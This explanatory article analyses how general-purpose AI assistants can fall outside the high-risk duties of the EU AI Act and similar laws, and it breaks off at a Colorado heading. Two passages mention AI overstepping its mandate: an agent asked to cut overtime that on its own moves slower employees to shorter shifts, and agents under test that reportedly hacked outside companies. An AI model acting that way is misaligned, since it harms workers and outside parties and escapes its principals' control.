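# General-purpose AI and laws that list regulated domains: how a capable model can escape obligations, and how the gap could be closed

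## How AI laws list regulated uses, and where general models fit

Several laws on artificial intelligence (AI) list domains, such as hiring, credit, education or policing, and place their heaviest duties on systems used in those listed domains. The European Union's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the fullest example. Some US state laws similarly attach duties to "consequential decisions", which are decisions about a person's access to something important, such as a job, a loan or health care. General-purpose AI models fit awkwardly into these laws because they can do work in many listed domains although nobody sells them for any of those domains, and users can repurpose them without any technical change.

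### Models, systems, providers and deployers

Suppose a company trains a large language model, adds a chat window and user accounts, and sells the result as an office assistant. The model is the trained component that turns input into output, and the whole assistant is the system. European lawmakers deliberately distinguished the two in the preamble to the Act. *Recital 97* (reproduced on ai-act-law.eu) describes models as essential components of AI systems but not systems on their own, because they need further parts such as a user interface.

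*Article 3* of the Act, in the European Commission's online edition, defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can go into a variety of downstream products. It defines a general-purpose AI system as one that is based on such a model and can itself serve a variety of purposes, whether people use it directly or build it into something else. The office assistant is a general-purpose AI system.

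A provider is whoever develops a system or model, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, for money or free of charge. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses a system under its own authority, except for private purposes. In the example, the company is the provider of both the model and the assistant. A furniture retailer that buys fifty subscriptions for its staff is a deployer. An employee who uses the assistant at home to plan a holiday is neither. If another software firm licenses the model and builds a tool for answering customer complaints, that firm becomes the provider of the tool, and the original company remains the provider of the model.

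### Classification by intended purpose

The Act sorts AI systems into four levels of risk. The top level covers nine banned practices, including social scoring, and the European Commission's overview page *AI Act* lists them all. High-risk systems come next and carry the heaviest duties. Chatbots and generators of synthetic content carry lighter transparency duties, such as telling people they are dealing with a machine. All other systems carry no duties under the risk levels. In its FAQ, the Commission cites an estimate, made while officials were preparing the proposal, that 85% of AI systems would be in this last group. The estimate predates the spread of chat assistants and measures the share of systems, not uses, so it is a poor guide to how much AI use escapes the duties today.

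Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended purpose. Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the specific context and conditions of use, as the provider specifies it in the instructions for use, promotional or sales materials and statements, and technical documentation. The evidence of purpose therefore consists entirely of the provider's own statements. The definition does not include the system's capabilities or how customers actually use it. Article 3 separately defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour, but the classification rules do not depend on it.

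Under the European Commission's checklist *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, a provider first determines whether its product is an AI system, then identifies the product's intended purpose, and only then checks the lists for a match.

*Article 6*, in the European Commission's edition, sets out two ways an AI system can be classed as high-risk. The first covers a system that is a product under EU product-safety law, or a safety component of one, if that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. AI in a surgical robot is a typical case. The second covers systems with a use listed in Annex III, which lists sensitive uses. The provider of an Annex III system can claim an exemption if the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must document that assessment and register the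 system, and a system that profiles individuals can never be exempt. The European Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk classification (2026) interpret these rules but are not binding.

### The eight areas of Annex III and the duties that follow

*Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, groups the listed uses into eight areas. The 2026 amendment to the Act did not change the list.

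| Area | One listed use |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Recognising people's emotions from biometric data |
| Critical infrastructure | Serving as a safety component in the supply of water, gas or electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding who gains admission to a school or university |
| Employment and management of workers | Filtering job applications |
| Essential private and public services | Assessing a person's creditworthiness |
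| Law enforcement | Evaluating the reliability of evidence in a criminal investigation |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Helping authorities examine asylum applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Helping a court research the law and apply it to the facts |

Annex III lists specific uses rather than whole sectors. In insurance, it covers the pricing of life and health policies for individuals, but not car or home policies. It includes credit scoring but expressly excepts the detection of financial fraud. A program that drafts lesson plans is used in education but matches none of the four education entries. Almost every entry also opens with the words "AI systems intended to be used", so coverage also depends on the provider's stated purpose. A user of a general-purpose assistant can move quickly from an unlisted use to a listed one. An employee might ask it to summarise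 the minutes of a meeting, which is outside Annex III, and a minute later ask it to rank six job applicants, which is on the list.

*High-risk AI systems*, from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), summarizes what the provider of a high-risk system must do. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, use training and test data that meet quality criteria, and complete technical documentation before launch. It must also arrange for record-keeping and human oversight, reach a suitable level of accuracy and cybersecurity, give deployers instructions, and register the system in an EU database. Before the system goes on sale, the provider or an outside body must demonstrate in a conformity assessment that it meets the requirements, and monitoring continues afterwards.

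Several of these duties assume that the provider knows what the system will be used for. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, point out that in the draft Act the intended purpose determined what a provider had to test, what level of accuracy was appropriate and how long to keep records. A maker of software for sorting CVs can check it for bias against protected groups and need not test much else. The maker of an office assistant has no similar limit on what to test. Even a provider willing to accept the high-risk duties would have to decide which of the assistant's many possible uses to test, and this difficulty affects every proposal for wider coverage.

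### The second track: duties for general-purpose models

Chapter V of the Act also sets rules for general-purpose AI models. According to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025, last updated in October 2026), the Act regulates systems according to the risks they pose and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. A model provider's duties therefore do not depend on any listed use.

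Under Article 53, model providers' basic duty is to document technical information about the model, as the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains. According to the Commission's later questions and answers on these models, this is meant to help companies further down the chain understand a model well enough to build on it and meet their own obligations. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act treats as posing systemic risk (large-scale risk specific to models at the frontier), must also assess and manage that risk. A compute threshold, based on the number of calculations used in training, helps to identify these models. A company cannot avoid the duties for model providers simply by keeping the model inside its own product, because if it makes that product available on the EU market, the model normally counts as being on the market as well.

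So the maker of the office assistant has duties under Chapter V. However, the International Association of Privacy Professionals' *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* (2024) stresses that Chapter V does not address general-purpose AI *systems*, such as the assistant itself, which remain under the ordinary risk levels. A company can document its model fully and still sell an assistant that is not high-risk, because its sales material describes office work. The documentation duty does not require the company to find out how fairly the assistant ranks job applicants.

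Lawmakers anticipated that general-purpose systems would be used in listed domains. Under Recital 85 (ai-act-law.eu), such systems may be high-risk systems by themselves or components of other high-risk systems, and their providers should cooperate closely with the providers of those systems. The binding rule is in *Article 25* (European Commission edition). Anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, expressly including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk becomes its provider and takes on the provider's duties. The original provider is no longer considered the provider of that specific system.

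### How the two tracks arose

The Act's concept of intended purpose comes from product-safety law, where it works well. Boine and Rolnick give the example of geotextiles, permeable fabrics that engineers use to drain or reinforce ground. A manufacturer must meet one European standard to sell the fabric for roads and another to sell it for dams. The material may be identical, but the danger depends on the use, and the manufacturer knows which use it is selling for.

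When the Commission applied this approach to AI, the systems under public discussion also each did a single task. Its White Paper of February 2020 followed years of argument about COMPAS, a statistical program that American courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend, and about racial bias in facial recognition. The Commission's proposal of April 2021 kept the White Paper's approach and had no rules for general-purpose AI. By then OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which had no particular intended purpose, had been out for ten months. Boine and Rolnick call this path dependence, because the text followed from the earlier debate even though the technology had since changed.

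The rules for general-purpose AI were added during negotiations between the Council, which represents the member states, and the European Parliament. Boine and Rolnick write that policymakers recognised the gap after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and then tried to fit "a square peg into a round hole". The legal scholar Smuha's note on *Regulation 2024/1689* (2025) also links the addition to the rapid spread of generative AI. Work on the rules seems to have begun slightly earlier, because the position the Council settled on 6 December 2022, a date given in European Sources Online's chronology, already contained articles on general-purpose systems. Officials could hardly have drafted these in the week since ChatGPT appeared. Parliament adopted its position in June 2023, the two institutions reached a deal that December, and the Act appeared in the Official Journal on 12 July 2024.

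Boine and Rolnick criticised Parliament's 2023 version of the Act, and the final Act has a fuller chapter on models. Their objection to the rules for systems is less outdated, because the final Act kept word for word the definition of intended purpose that they quote from the draft.

### The dates after the 2026 amendment

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for Annex III systems and a year later for product-related ones, but the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on 27 July 2026. The duties now start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and on 2 August 2028 for product-related systems. According to the regulation's preamble, the reasons were delays in the technical standards that providers need and in setting up national authorities. The European standards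 bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's briefing. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The model track is further along. Its duties have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market at that date were given two more years to comply, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The amendment also gave the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, sole competence over systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both the model and the system, with some exceptions. This would include the office assistant.

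High-risk systems already on the market when the duties take effect are exempt unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. It is unclear from the wording how this would apply to an assistant that went on sale in 2026 and that a customer starts using for hiring in 2028, with no change in design.

The amendment ties the definition of a safety component more closely to the purpose the provider determines, although a component still counts if its failure would endanger people. But lawmakers went beyond purpose in the newest of the nine bans, which covers systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. Since 2 December 2026, a provider breaks that ban by supplying a system meant to produce such material, or one that can foreseeably and reproducibly generate it and lacks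 adequate safeguards. EU lawmakers can evidently write a rule that goes beyond the provider's stated purpose, but they have done so for one narrow and very serious harm and not for Annex III.

### The gap, with and without intent

A vendor of software for filtering job applications has to state that purpose to sell it. This makes the product high-risk, and from December 2027 the vendor will owe all the duties above. The personnel manager at the furniture retailer can paste forty CVs into the office assistant and ask for the best five. The applicants face much the same danger of unfair rejection, but the assistant's provider never stated a hiring purpose, so the assistant is not high-risk when judged by the provider's own documents. An article in CEE Legal Matters, *How AI's Intended Purpose Could Define Companies' EU Regulatory Burden*, names ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot as products that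 fit the concept of intended purpose badly for this reason. If anyone has the high-risk duties, it would have to be the retailer under Article 25, and the retailer may not know that its use of the assistant could have legal consequences.

A provider evades the duties if it knows that customers buy its assistant to screen applicants, designs features for them, and keeps the word "recruitment" out of its brochures. A deployer evades them if it avoids a specialised hiring tool because that tool comes with obligations. The personnel manager with the forty CVs is probably not evading them. The provider described its product honestly, and the manager wanted to save time. The gap comes from a definition that suits products whose makers know what the products will be used for.

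The two cases need different remedies. An authority can punish a provider for misleading brochures that conceal the real purpose of its product. That would not help the retailer's applicants, because every document in their case is accurate. To protect them, either lawmakers would have to change the coverage rule (the test that decides which systems, models or organisations a set of duties applies to), or someone would have to notice that the use had changed and hold the retailer to Article 25.

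## How a general model can end up outside the listed uses

The high-risk duties apply to an Annex III system only when several conditions are all met. The activity must be within the scope of the Act, the system's intended purpose must match an entry in Annex III, and the provider must not be entitled to the exemption in Article 6(3). If the provider supplied the system for another purpose, somebody must also have changed that purpose, because Article 25 turns a customer into a provider only after such a change. A general-purpose model can fail any of these conditions, and the duties that remain depend on which one it fails.

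The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), dated 19 May, gives the most detailed official reading of the conditions. It came out about three and a half months late, and the compliance vendor Secure Privacy (2026) expected the final text at the end of the year. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, and it has had few chances to rule on these readings because the high-risk duties have not yet started.

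### A stated purpose that omits the listed uses

Classification follows the provider's stated purpose, so a provider can try to keep a general assistant out of Annex III by not mentioning hiring or credit, or by forbidding such uses in its terms of service. By January 2025, some providers were forbidding such uses to try to minimise their regulatory exposure, according to a comment piece by Luca Bertuzzi for MLex, a regulatory news service.

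Under the draft, if a provider presents its system as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission would deem the intended purpose to include them, particularly where they are feasible and foreseeable. An exclusion has to be clear, concrete and consistent across all the provider's materials. Excluding a use in the terms of service would not be enough if the provider's examples or marketing promote it. For example, a company could not rely on terms that forbid recruitment if it also published a tutorial on shortlisting candidates.

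The remaining case is a provider that consistently excludes listed uses but whose customers pursue them anyway. Because the provider does not intend the assistant for those uses, it owes no risk management, conformity assessment or registration for it. It still has its duties as a model provider under Chapter V and the transparency duties for chatbots. A customer who uses the assistant for a listed purpose may become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25.

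According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), the user of a tool such as Copilot or ChatGPT defines its intended purpose in the regulatory sense, because the user determines the specific use. This would apply even when the provider has excluded no uses. The reading is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which bases intended purpose only on what the provider has written. It also differs from the Commission's draft, which would hold the provider responsible if it sells an assistant for every purpose and excludes none.

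An exclusion also affects the help a customer can expect. When a customer becomes the new provider, Article 25(2) normally requires the original provider to supply information, technical access and other assistance. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the information systems professor Daniel Schnurr for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank, points out that Article 25(4) has no such exception. That provision separately requires suppliers of components for high-risk systems to agree in writing what information and assistance they will give. It is therefore unclear whether a provider that has forbidden high-risk use still has to help. If it does not, a customer who ignored the ban could have to complete a conformity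 assessment for a system that the original provider may refuse to explain.

### Harmful uses that are on no list

A provider can describe its product honestly and still owe no high-risk duties if the product's purpose matches none of the uses listed in Annex III. The European Commission calls the list exhaustive and expects most AI systems in its eight areas to fall outside the listed uses. Article 25 does not add high-risk duties when a customer moves a system to an unlisted use, because that change does not make the system high-risk.

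The Commission's examples show how fine the boundaries are. A system that follows a person through a crowd by their red scarf is outside the biometrics entries because it uses no biometric data, while one that follows a fugitive by comparing their gait with a stored profile is inside them. Inferring emotion from the way someone types relies on biometric data, but inferring it from the content of the text does not. Language models mostly work on content, so a chat assistant can estimate from an email how angry or distressed the writer is without falling under the entry on emotion recognition. Another entry might cover the use if, say, an employer did this to monitor staff.

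Similar distinctions apply in finance. A tool that scores the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, while one that scores companies is not, even when the owner personally guarantees the company's loan. When an accounting firm uses AI to meet its duty under EU law to detect money laundering, it acts on its own behalf and not for the police, so the law enforcement entries do not apply.

Lawmakers have pointed to a harmful use that is not on the list. The European Union's 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for checking AI systems for bias to systems that are not high-risk, letting their providers and deployers process sensitive data under strict safeguards. The preamble gives the example of software that scores applications for public permits or licences, where bias can keep whole groups from public services. The amendment added no entry to Annex III.

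Other harms have little to do with decisions about individuals. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), written by 96 experts and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, covers risks such as cyber offence, biological and chemical attacks, and loss of control over AI. Annex III has no entry for any of them. The systemic-risk duties in Chapter V fill part of this gap, but only for the most capable models. A smaller model that is good at finding ways into computer networks would be subject only to the basic model duties, and a system built on it might not be subject to any duties specific to that danger.

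The Commission reviews the list every year and can add uses to it by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, if certain conditions are met, but a new ban requires a full amendment of the Act. Lawmakers banned systems that produce intimate images without consent only after such systems were in widespread use, which they give in the preamble as a reason for the ban. Until lawmakers or the Commission act, a harmful unlisted use is subject to any existing bans and transparency rules that apply, and to other laws, such as those on data protection, consumer protection and workers' rights.

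### Staff who drift into a listed use

CERRE works through four uses of one chat assistant, whose provider complies with the model duties and has not put the assistant on the market as a high-risk system. The easiest case is a recruiting tool. A company licenses the assistant and builds a tool that sends it a job description and a batch of CVs through a programming interface, along with a prepared prompt, and returns a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company has changed the purpose from general assistance to recruitment, so under Article 25 it becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even though it has not changed the model. The same applies if the company keeps the tool in-house, because putting a system into service includes supplying it for one's own use.

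In the next variant, the company gives the same assistant to all its employees, including those in human resources. The HR staff still screen and rank candidates by hand, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs and transcripts, and some also use it to compare candidates systematically by skills, experience and degrees. CERRE considers it unclear whether this use is close enough to a high-risk purpose to make the company a provider.

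The comparisons, at least, look like a listed task. The European Commission takes the view in its draft guidelines that human involvement does not affect whether a purpose is on the list, so a vendor selling a dedicated tool for comparing candidates could not avoid the obligations by pointing out that a person makes the final choice. It is harder to tell whether anyone has changed the assistant's purpose. No manager decided to use it for recruitment, and there may be no document describing it as a recruitment tool.

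In CERRE's university variant, it is uncertain whether the task is on the list at all, even before considering who changed the purpose. Teaching staff ask the assistant to draft assignments and exam exercises from course materials, and to write sample solutions that staff then use to grade students' answers by hand. Annex III lists systems that evaluate learning outcomes. Drafting a question does not evaluate anyone, but a wrong sample solution could lead staff to deduct marks from every student who answered correctly.

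Schnurr traces much of this difficulty to the lack of a baseline. For a high-risk system, the conformity assessment provides one by fixing the purpose that the provider has assessed and the changes it expects. The Act defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in that assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the assessed purpose. CERRE gives the example of a retailer whose screening system has passed an assessment for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The HR department later uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, and feeds it attendance records and performance reviews. An authority can check the assessment and see that it did not cover promotions.

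A general chat assistant has no initial conformity assessment, because it was not high-risk when it went on sale. An authority would instead have to compare the new use with the provider's description of the product, and a description such as "helps with office work" covers summarising both CVs and meetings. The authority would learn little more from the customer, because a retailer that uses an assistant internally writes no sales materials, instructions or technical documents for it.

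If regulators set a low threshold for a change of purpose, many ordinary deployers would become providers and would have to complete conformity assessments for an assistant they did not build. CERRE warns that this could run counter to the Act's proportionate approach. Its sympathy for deployers and providers deserves some caution, since the paper's series had support or input from CERRE members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, although the think tank asserts its independence. Even so, the practical problem is real. A high threshold, however, would leave the applicants in the HR variant without the protection that Annex III was meant to give them.

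CERRE asks the AI Office to issue guidance on systems that drift into high-risk purposes through the everyday actions of staff. At the time of the May draft, the Commission was preparing separate guidelines on Article 25. If such drift does not count as a change of purpose, the employer remains the deployer of an ordinary system and has none of the high-risk duties. It must still take measures to support its staff's AI literacy, a duty that the European Union softened in 2026 from an obligation to ensure literacy. Data protection law also still applies to the CVs. If an authority later decides that drift does count, the employer may have been an unregistered provider for months.

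### Tasks presented as narrow or preparatory

A provider can also accept that its system falls under a listed use but argue that the system plays only a minor part in it. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system that meets any one of four conditions. The exemption does not apply to the product-safety systems covered by Article 6(1). The examples below come from the European Commission's draft.

| Condition: the system is intended to ... | Example that could qualify | Example that would not |
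|---|---|---|
| Perform a narrow procedural task | Sorting applications to a school by the grade applied for | Scoring or ranking files, or labelling them "useful" and "less useful" |
| Improve the result of a completed human activity | Flagging errors or contradictions in finished work | Proposing a substantially different solution |
| Detect decision-making patterns or deviations from them, without replacing or influencing the completed human assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Comparing officials' completed eligibility checks with past ones for quality control | Inferring criteria from past decisions and proposing a new assessment |
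| Perform a preparatory task for an assessment | Giving an official the legal provisions relevant to a benefits decision | Recommending an outcome in the individual case |

A provider may treat a system as exempt if it meets one of the conditions, even though some risk remains, because there is no separate test of whether the system is actually dangerous. However, the Commission reads the conditions narrowly, because they are exceptions to rules that protect fundamental rights, and adds that the system should not materially influence the outcome of the decision. A provider cannot qualify for the exemption just by requiring a human to approve the output. It also cannot split a decision into small modules and exempt each one, because under the draft, components that jointly influence a decision count as a single system.

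A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate personal aspects such as work performance, health, reliability or behaviour. Sorting people by age, sex or height is not necessarily profiling, because it need not involve prediction or judgement about them. The Commission gives the example of a tool that looks for deviations in a company's past recruitment decisions. The tool could meet the condition on decision-making patterns, but it loses the exemption if it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics.

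For hiring, the profiling rule closes most of this route. A system that ranks applicants by suitability uses personal data to judge each person's ability, so it is profiling however early in the process it runs. Systems that summarise applications are harder to classify. The Commission would let a system scan, index and file the documents in a visa application if it does not rank, filter out or hide any of them in a way that evaluates them. A language model that reduces a four-page CV to five lines leaves most of it out, and if the recruiter reads only the summary, what the model omits can affect who gets an interview. A provider would have some trouble defending that as a purely procedural task.

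Neither the provider nor the deployer of an exempt system has the high-risk duties. Before launch, however, the provider must write an assessment that describes the system's intended purpose and explains why it falls under Annex III, which exemption condition it meets and why it does not profile anyone. The provider must also register the system in the EU database, where the Commission encourages customers to look it up. Market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check products on sale, can demand the assessment at any time and reclassify the system under Article 80. They can also penalize the provider if they find that it misclassified the system to circumvent the rules.

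A provider that claims the exemption has therefore told the authorities that its system falls under a listed use, while the maker of a general assistant whose documents exclude every listed use has registered nothing. That maker could rarely claim the exemption anyway, because each condition refers to a particular task that the provider intends the system to perform. The exemption matters more for specialised products built on general models.

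### Agents that take on a listed task by themselves

In CERRE's last variant, the provider adds agentic features to the chat assistant so it can plan, use external tools and act with much less supervision. If a company then connects the assistant to its internal systems, the agent may contribute to a high-risk purpose even though nobody deployed it for that.

A manager at the furniture retailer might ask such an agent to cut next month's overtime bill. The agent reads the shift records, works out which employees are slowest at closing time and moves them to shorter shifts. Although the manager's request to save money is not a listed use, the agent has allocated work according to individual behaviour, which is listed under the management of workers.

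*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes goal autonomy, which stays with the human user, from solution autonomy, which the user grants to the agent. The agent chooses the means, and can recruit other AI systems and act directly on outside systems. Intended purpose fits this arrangement poorly, because the human specifies only the goal and the agent may enter a listed use while pursuing it. CERRE finds Article 25(1)(c) ill-suited to agents because it presupposes that someone has changed the system's purpose.

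Osmond and Jego (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, go further and call reliance on a static intended purpose the Act's "foundational flaw". They argue that an agent generates its intermediate steps as it runs, so the original developer cannot foresee them. They also think the division between provider and deployer breaks down. In their example, a deployer takes an openly available language model, wraps it in software that lets it act repeatedly on its own results, and gives it access to a live database. The deployer thereby changes what the system can do far more than an ordinary customer would, and Osmond and Jego find no clear framework in the Act for deciding who is responsible for the result.

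Another part of their paper shows that their argument about foreseeability is too strong. They criticise the UK data protection regulator for worrying that an agent's purposes may be "too wide", arguing that the system prompt and the tools the agent can reach strictly limit its purpose. If so, a company can predict the kinds of task an agent might take on even when it cannot predict each step. A retailer that gives an agent access to staff records and the power to edit the rota can expect it to make decisions about workers. The retailer could reasonably bear some responsibility for those decisions, but the test in Article 25 as written is whether someone changed the system's purpose, and granting access to a rota does not obviously change it.

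The Commission's draft leaves the overtime example unresolved, because its rule on combined systems covers agents only where their linked actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose, and nobody intended one. The provider might still be responsible if it had marketed the agent for every kind of office task without excluding the listed uses. Otherwise, the high-risk duties may apply to no one. The provider still has its duties for the model, and employment and data protection law still apply to the retailer.

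Reed and colleagues, whose research received funding from Microsoft, would hold the organisation that uses the agent mainly responsible, but would also consider the responsibility of developers and intermediaries, based on what each knows and controls. CERRE does not settle how to divide responsibility between the agent's provider and the operator in whose environment it acts, and asks for guidance on this.

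### Activities outside the scope of the Act

Several of the exclusions in Article 2 go further than the routes above, because they remove the bans and transparency rules as well as the high-risk duties. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), gives the exclusions' current wording.

The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as anyone, whether a ministry or a private contractor, supplies or uses them exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Because of the words "in so far", the exclusion depends on how the system is used. A defence ministry can run a general assistant for military planning outside the Act while a retailer uses the same product within it. If an immigration office borrowed the ministry's copy to help examine asylum applications, the use would no longer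 be exclusively military. The Act still covers ordinary policing, which has its own area in Annex III. The exclusion refers only to AI systems, so a company that sells the underlying general-purpose model on the EU market appears to keep its Chapter V duties.

The Act excludes systems and models built and used only for scientific research and development. A commercial general-purpose model does not qualify merely because a laboratory uses it. A second exclusion, which matters more to AI companies, covers research, testing and development before a system or model goes on the market. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which the Act defines as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulation.

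The distinction between development and release is hard to apply to general-purpose models. CERRE describes how developers put unreleased models on public comparison sites such as LMArena, send a random share of existing users to a new version, or offer private previews to selected business customers. Some of these practices fall between the two. Companies can test a high-risk system in the real world under Article 60, with a testing plan, registration, official oversight and the informed consent of the people involved. CERRE finds no equivalent procedure for general-purpose models or for systems that are not high-risk. A private preview therefore either counts as exempt development or triggers the full duties. Where to draw that line has become more contentious since AI agents under test hacked outside companies in 2026. If a preview customer uses the new version to compare job applicants,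 the applicants face the same risk however the preview is classified.

If a provider uses the Article 6(3) exemption to classify its own system as not high-risk, its real-world tests also fall outside the Article 60 safeguards, which apply only to systems classified as high-risk. CERRE notes that much then depends on the quality of the provider's written assessment, which an authority may examine only later.

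Companies that modify a general-purpose model for internal use may also fall outside the duties for model providers. Under Recital 97, these duties should not apply to a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and the use does not affect people's rights. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk. CERRE points out that "essential" is vague, since a back-office model can gradually come to support a service for customers. A model that ranks job applicants would probably not qualify, because it would affect people's rights. Even if it did, the recital concerns only the model duties, so a hiring system that a company builds for itself can still be high-risk.

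The Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or transparency rules. An open-source hiring tool is therefore still covered, but the Act may impose no duties on an open-source system with no listed purpose until someone puts it to a listed use.

Finally, the Act does not impose deployer duties on individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional activities. Parents can ask an assistant to choose between three babysitters without having to arrange human oversight or keep records. The exclusion does not change the provider's duties. Whether it applies depends on the activity, not on who owns the account, so a manager who ranks job applicants at home with a personal subscription is still doing professional work, although the employer may never learn of it.

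## The view that whoever puts a model to a listed use should carry the duties

When the furniture retailer ranks job applicants with its office assistant, the retailer, not the assistant's maker, has chosen that use. One response to the gap would therefore place the duties for a listed use on whoever puts the model to that use, and leave the maker of a general model with few or none of them. The Business Software Alliance (BSA), a trade group for software companies, supports this approach and has criticized the paragraph of the Commission's draft guidelines that would treat an unrestricted assistant as intended for listed uses. Among academics, Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* that the law should generally regulate uses instead of models.

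Two laws already follow this view in part. Article 25 of the EU AI Act treats some customers as providers, and a Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 gives organisations that use AI their own, lighter duties.

### The case for regulating uses

The assistant's list of five names does harm only when an employer uses it to reject the other thirty-five applicants. The employer can change its hiring procedure, and it knows things that affect how much harm results, such as what the job requires and whether anyone reads the rejected CVs. The assistant's maker knows none of these things when it releases the product, so a duty to control the risks of hiring would force it to guess how thousands of employers hire.

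Lists also record political choices. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) expressly excludes advertising, search, content moderation and fraud prevention, among other activities. Attaching the duties to every general model would override those exclusions. This argument is weaker where a list omits a use without expressly excluding it. Annex III does not mention the permit-scoring software that EU lawmakers cited as an example of harmful bias.

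Wang and colleagues begin with older, task-specific programs. Tools for hiring, credit scoring and tenant screening all support decisions about people, so they raise similar concerns about fairness, transparency and accountability. One set of rules can sensibly cover them all. A general model can do the same work, but it can also write children's stories, draft legal documents and suggest computer code, which raise concerns about age-appropriate content, invented citations and security flaws. No single regulatory goal fits all of these uses. They share the model's technical properties, such as its size and the computing power used to train it, but regulators can learn little about most harms from these properties, even though they are easy to measure. Rules for the model itself therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

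Testing poses the same difficulty. The developer of a task-specific tool can hold back some data with known outcomes and check the tool's predictions against them. A general model has no single task to check, so evaluators use benchmark questions about broad abilities. Wang and colleagues consider these scores to be often only weakly linked to performance on real tasks. Results also change with prompting and further training. A manager who asks for "the best five" may get a different shortlist from one who supplies written criteria, and only a test of the retailer's own procedure would reveal the difference.

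Companies can also avoid rules that target a technology by switching to another one. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted those altered with recombinant DNA, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation, which cause random mutations and can produce crops with similar commercial traits and comparable or even greater risks. A rule about ranking job applicants would apply whatever kind of program did the ranking. This argument supports rules based on actual use, but it counts against the EU's reliance on stated purpose, because rewording a brochure is even easier than switching technology.

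The paper accepts technical rules as an exception when use-based rules are impractical, the harm is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and the benefits outweigh the costs. Its examples include help with biological weapons and filters that stop image generators from producing intimate images of real people. It also rejects the idea that companies at the start of the supply chain should escape responsibility, since they keep control over the systems they release and have great market power. The paper therefore strongly supports letting the use trigger the duties, but gives much less support for placing all of them on the user.

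### How Article 25 transfers the duties

Article 25 makes a distributor, importer, deployer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system in any of three situations.

| What the third party does | Status of the system beforehand | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Puts its own name or trademark on the system | High-risk | A staffing agency sells another firm's CV-ranking tool under its own brand |
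| Makes a substantial modification, after which the system is still high-risk | High-risk | An employer retrains a CV-ranking tool to score video interviews, which the original assessment did not foresee |
| Changes the intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk | Not high-risk; may be general-purpose | A software firm turns an office assistant into a recruitment tool |

Of the three situations in Article 25, only a change of purpose can apply to an assistant that was not already high-risk. If a system is rebranded, the parties may agree by contract to divide the obligations differently, but Article 25 has no such provision for the other two situations. Under a separate rule, the manufacturer of a regulated product becomes the provider of a high-risk AI safety component sold or put into service under the manufacturer's name.

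The new provider takes on the full provider duties in Article 16. The original company remains the provider of the copies it supplies to everyone else, and must cooperate closely with the new provider of this one. The 2026 amendment spelled out what this includes where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance;
- information about known limitations and failure modes;
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation.

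All of this is subject to trade secret and intellectual property protections, so the two companies may still disagree about how much the original provider has to reveal.

An original provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk use owes none of this help. Read literally, the exception means that none of the paragraph applies, including the sentence that ends the original provider's status as provider. But the exception's closing words mention only the duties to cooperate and hand over documentation, which suggests that lawmakers did not intend the wider effect.

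A provider that consistently excludes high-risk uses can keep its assistant from being classed as high-risk, and so avoid the high-risk duties. The same policy can also free it from helping a customer who takes on those duties. A fair defence of this is that a company selling an office assistant should not have to support a use it has forbidden, and a customer who wants to screen applicants can buy a product made for that.

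A customer who goes ahead anyway may still be able to rely on Article 25(4), the separate rule on written agreements with suppliers. The European Commission's consolidated text exempts suppliers from this rule if they release tools and components under free and open-source licences, but not if they release general-purpose models. The developer of a freely downloadable language model would therefore seemingly need a written agreement with every firm that builds a hiring tool on it, including firms it has never heard of. The AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

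### Colorado's law and the test of actual use

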